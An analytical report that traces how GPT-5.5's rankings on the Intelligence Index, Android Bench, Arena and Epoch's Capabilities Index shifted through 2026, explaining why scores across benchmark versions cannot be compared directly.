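The physics test shows how such a revision can lower a score. Artificial Analysis started with 70 problems and dropped the 30 that seven leading models had solved on all five attempts. A model that can solve those 30 and half of the remaining 40 would get 71% on the full set (50 out of 70) but 50% on the harder one (20 out of 40).

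Claude Fable 5.1's scores give some idea of the total effect. Artificial Analysis gave it 66 on 1 September, the firm's highest score until then. The top score on version 5 was 58, so Fable 5.1's score must have fallen by at least eight points in two months.

The safest way to place GPT-5.5 in October is to compare models only within the same version of the index. Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 by five points in June, Fable 5.1 led Fable 5 by four points in September, and Opus 5.5 led Fable 5.1 in October. GPT-5.5 was clearly well behind by then, but these margins can't be meaningfully added because a point represents a different amount in each version. Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index alongside version 5 to track capability over time on one scale.

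### Losing Android Bench in July

GPT-5.5 was still first in Google's table of 9 June, the day Fable 5 came out. Google didn't add Fable 5 until 8 July, so GPT-5.5's nine weeks at the top partly reflect how often Google updated the table and when it could get access to the new model.

When Google reran the older models in its new framework in July, it also added eight others, including Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, according to Lopez-Latorre. Fable 5 solved 84.5% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 80.2%. Google's 95% intervals overlap (79.9–88.8% for Fable 5 and 73.5–86.6% for GPT-5.5), but Fable 5's lead would be statistically significant if the correlation between the two models' task scores were about 0.76 or higher. Fable 5's run was also faster (8.0 hours against 11.4) and slightly cheaper ($133 against $138), even though Anthropic charged considerably more per token than OpenAI.

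Opus 4.8, which had ended GPT-5.5's lead on the Intelligence Index, ranked only sixth on Android Bench, with 72.4%. A developer who switched from GPT-5.5 to Opus 4.8 for Android work because of the index might have ended up with a worse model for that work.

The rerun also gave more support to GPT-5.5's earlier first place. Its lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro grew from 1.6 points to 6.5, which is about three standard errors if the correlation between the two models' task scores was 0.8. But the new framework may have suited GPT-5.5 better, since Gemini gained only 1.3 points from it.

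### A harder Android Bench

In September Google replaced Android Bench's 100 tasks with 30 much larger ones. The Android Developers Blog's *Android Bench 2.0* (2026) describes tasks that would take an engineer several days or even a week. Google also began testing models in their makers' own coding agents, such as Codex and Claude Code, instead of testing them all in the same simple harness.

GPT-6 Astra came first in September with 28.0%, followed by Fable 5.1 with 22.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5's successor, with 19.3%. Each model attempted each of the 30 tasks five times, and Astra succeeded in 42 of its 150 attempts. It failed all five attempts at 19 of the tasks, though many of these attempts came close. Its five attempts to convert a habit-tracking app to native Android code were 99% complete on average, but none passed all the tests.

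Claude Sonnet 5.5 took first place on Android Bench with 40.0% in the 26 October update. It was still first in Google's November table, four successful attempts ahead of Opus 5.5, which scored 37.3%. The benchmark has only 30 tasks, so the intervals are very wide, and Sonnet 5.5's runs from 24% to 56%.

GPT-5.5 wasn't listed in either month. Its 80.2% in July and Astra's 28.0% in September come from different tasks and harnesses, so they don't show which model was better. GPT-5.6 Terra's 4.7% on the new tasks is an indirect clue to how GPT-5.5 might have done, because OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* described Terra as competitive with GPT-5.5 at half the price. If that comparison held for week-long programming jobs, GPT-5.5 would have been near the bottom of the table. But companies usually make such claims about average performance, and GPT-5.5 could have been a good deal better than Terra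 at this kind of work.

### Arena by the autumn

Arena started a separate ranking for agents, called Agent Arena, on 4 June. It uses evidence from people's working sessions, such as whether they download the files a model makes, express disapproval or ask it to try again. According to Arena's changelog, Fable 5 joined on 10 June and GPT-5.5 at xhigh effort a day later, so GPT-5.5 could not have led the ranking before Fable 5 arrived.

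By 7 July, Fable 5 scored 16.58% above the average model and GPT-5.5 scored 8.66% above, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium*. GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was 6.62% above average. These may be the best models from three companies rather than the top three overall, in which case another Claude model could also have been ahead of GPT-5.5.

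That was still better than in the text ranking, where no OpenAI model placed above tenth on the same day. Agent Arena tests work closer to the long Codex jobs that GPT-5.5's admirers had praised. But its July scores can't be compared with later ones, because Arena changed two of its measures in the autumn. One of them, steerability, had counted only whether a model fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to do well.

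By October, GPT-5.5 had dropped out of Arena's top 20 for text. HelloGitHub's *October 2026 LM Ranking* (2026), a copy of Arena's table, lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1528 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro twentieth with 1487. Opus 4.7 in its thinking mode was still eighth with 1501. GPT-5.5 must have scored at least 14 points lower, which makes the reported one-point lead over Opus 4.7 look even less likely.

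Newer models account for most of the fall. GPT-5.5 was seventh in April. Of the 20 entries above it in October, 14 were newer and six were older. It seems to have kept roughly the same position among models of its own generation.

OpenAI's later models didn't do much better with voters. In Arena's table from mid-November, OpenAI's highest entry was 23rd. Its highest entry at GPT-5.5's price was 29th, but that may have been GPT-5.6 Sol, which cost the same, so GPT-5.5 was 29th at best. The top score by then was 1550.

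### Was 35 days a short lead?

GPT-5.5's 35-day lead on the Intelligence Index was short by earlier standards. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a separate index, the Capabilities Index. GPT-4 had the longest lead on that index, about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

These are different indexes, though, and on Epoch's the order was different too:

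| Model | Epoch score | Interval |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | 158.4–170.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | 158.2–169.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.6 | 156.4–165.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 158.3 | 154.6–165.9 |

On this measure, Opus 4.8 didn't overtake GPT-5.5, and Fable 5 scored just below GPT-5.5 Pro. OpenAI therefore kept first place for longer than it did on the Intelligence Index. The ordinary GPT-5.5 never led, because Pro came out on the same day. The intervals are so wide that Pro and Fable 5 were effectively tied.

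GPT-5.5's lead was also a normal length for 2026. Fable 5 stayed at the top of the Intelligence Index for less than seven weeks, until Claude Opus 5 passed it in late July with 61 points, as DeepLearning.AI reported in *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Opus 5 led for about five weeks before Fable 5.1 replaced it. When companies release new flagship models every month or two, even a very good one won't stay first for long. A short lead is therefore poor evidence that the early praise for GPT-5.5 was wrong.

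### What reviewers had expected

Mollick was right in April to expect further leaps. Mollick (2026) subtitled his review of Fable 5, published 47 days later, "Claude Fable represents another big jump in AI". He was judging his own prediction, but the Intelligence Index results support his view.

It also slightly supports his stronger claim that progress was speeding up. On the same version of the index, the best score rose by about three points in the nine weeks between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, then by 4.7 in the seven weeks between GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. But two intervals are too few to establish a trend, and points may be harder to gain near the top of the scale.

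The user sdmat, who thought OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 slightly unfinished, expected the next version within a month or two, which was nearly right. OpenAI published the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) on 26 June, just over two months after GPT-5.5 came out, but at the US government's request only a small group of trusted partners could use the models at first. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) followed on 9 July, with the wider release.

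It is harder to say whether GPT-5.6 fixed the problem. OpenAI called Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, "a step function better" than GPT-5.5, meaning a sudden jump. Mowshowitz thought this seemed accurate when he read the preview's safety report, and in *GPT-5.6* he judged Sol a substantial improvement but still short of Anthropic's Mythos. After the general release, he wrote in *Better Call Sol the Workhorse* that Sol and Fable were both excellent and both had a place in people's work. The software engineer Addy Osmani, in *Notes on GPT-5.6 "Sol"*, also called Sol "a genuinely strong model". But a model can be much better overall and still take instructions too literally, so this praise doesn't confirm sdmat's diagnosis.

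Mowshowitz had guessed in April that OpenAI's next versions would add function rather than raw ability. Terra fits this fairly well, since its main attraction was matching GPT-5.5's performance at half the cost. Sol fits it less well. It had the same price per token as GPT-5.5 but was only one point behind Fable 5 on the Intelligence Index in September, while GPT-5.5 had been five points behind in June. The index changed slightly between those months and Sol ran at a higher effort setting, so the gain may have been smaller than four points. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, is stronger evidence against the guess because it did far better than GPT-5.5 on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3.
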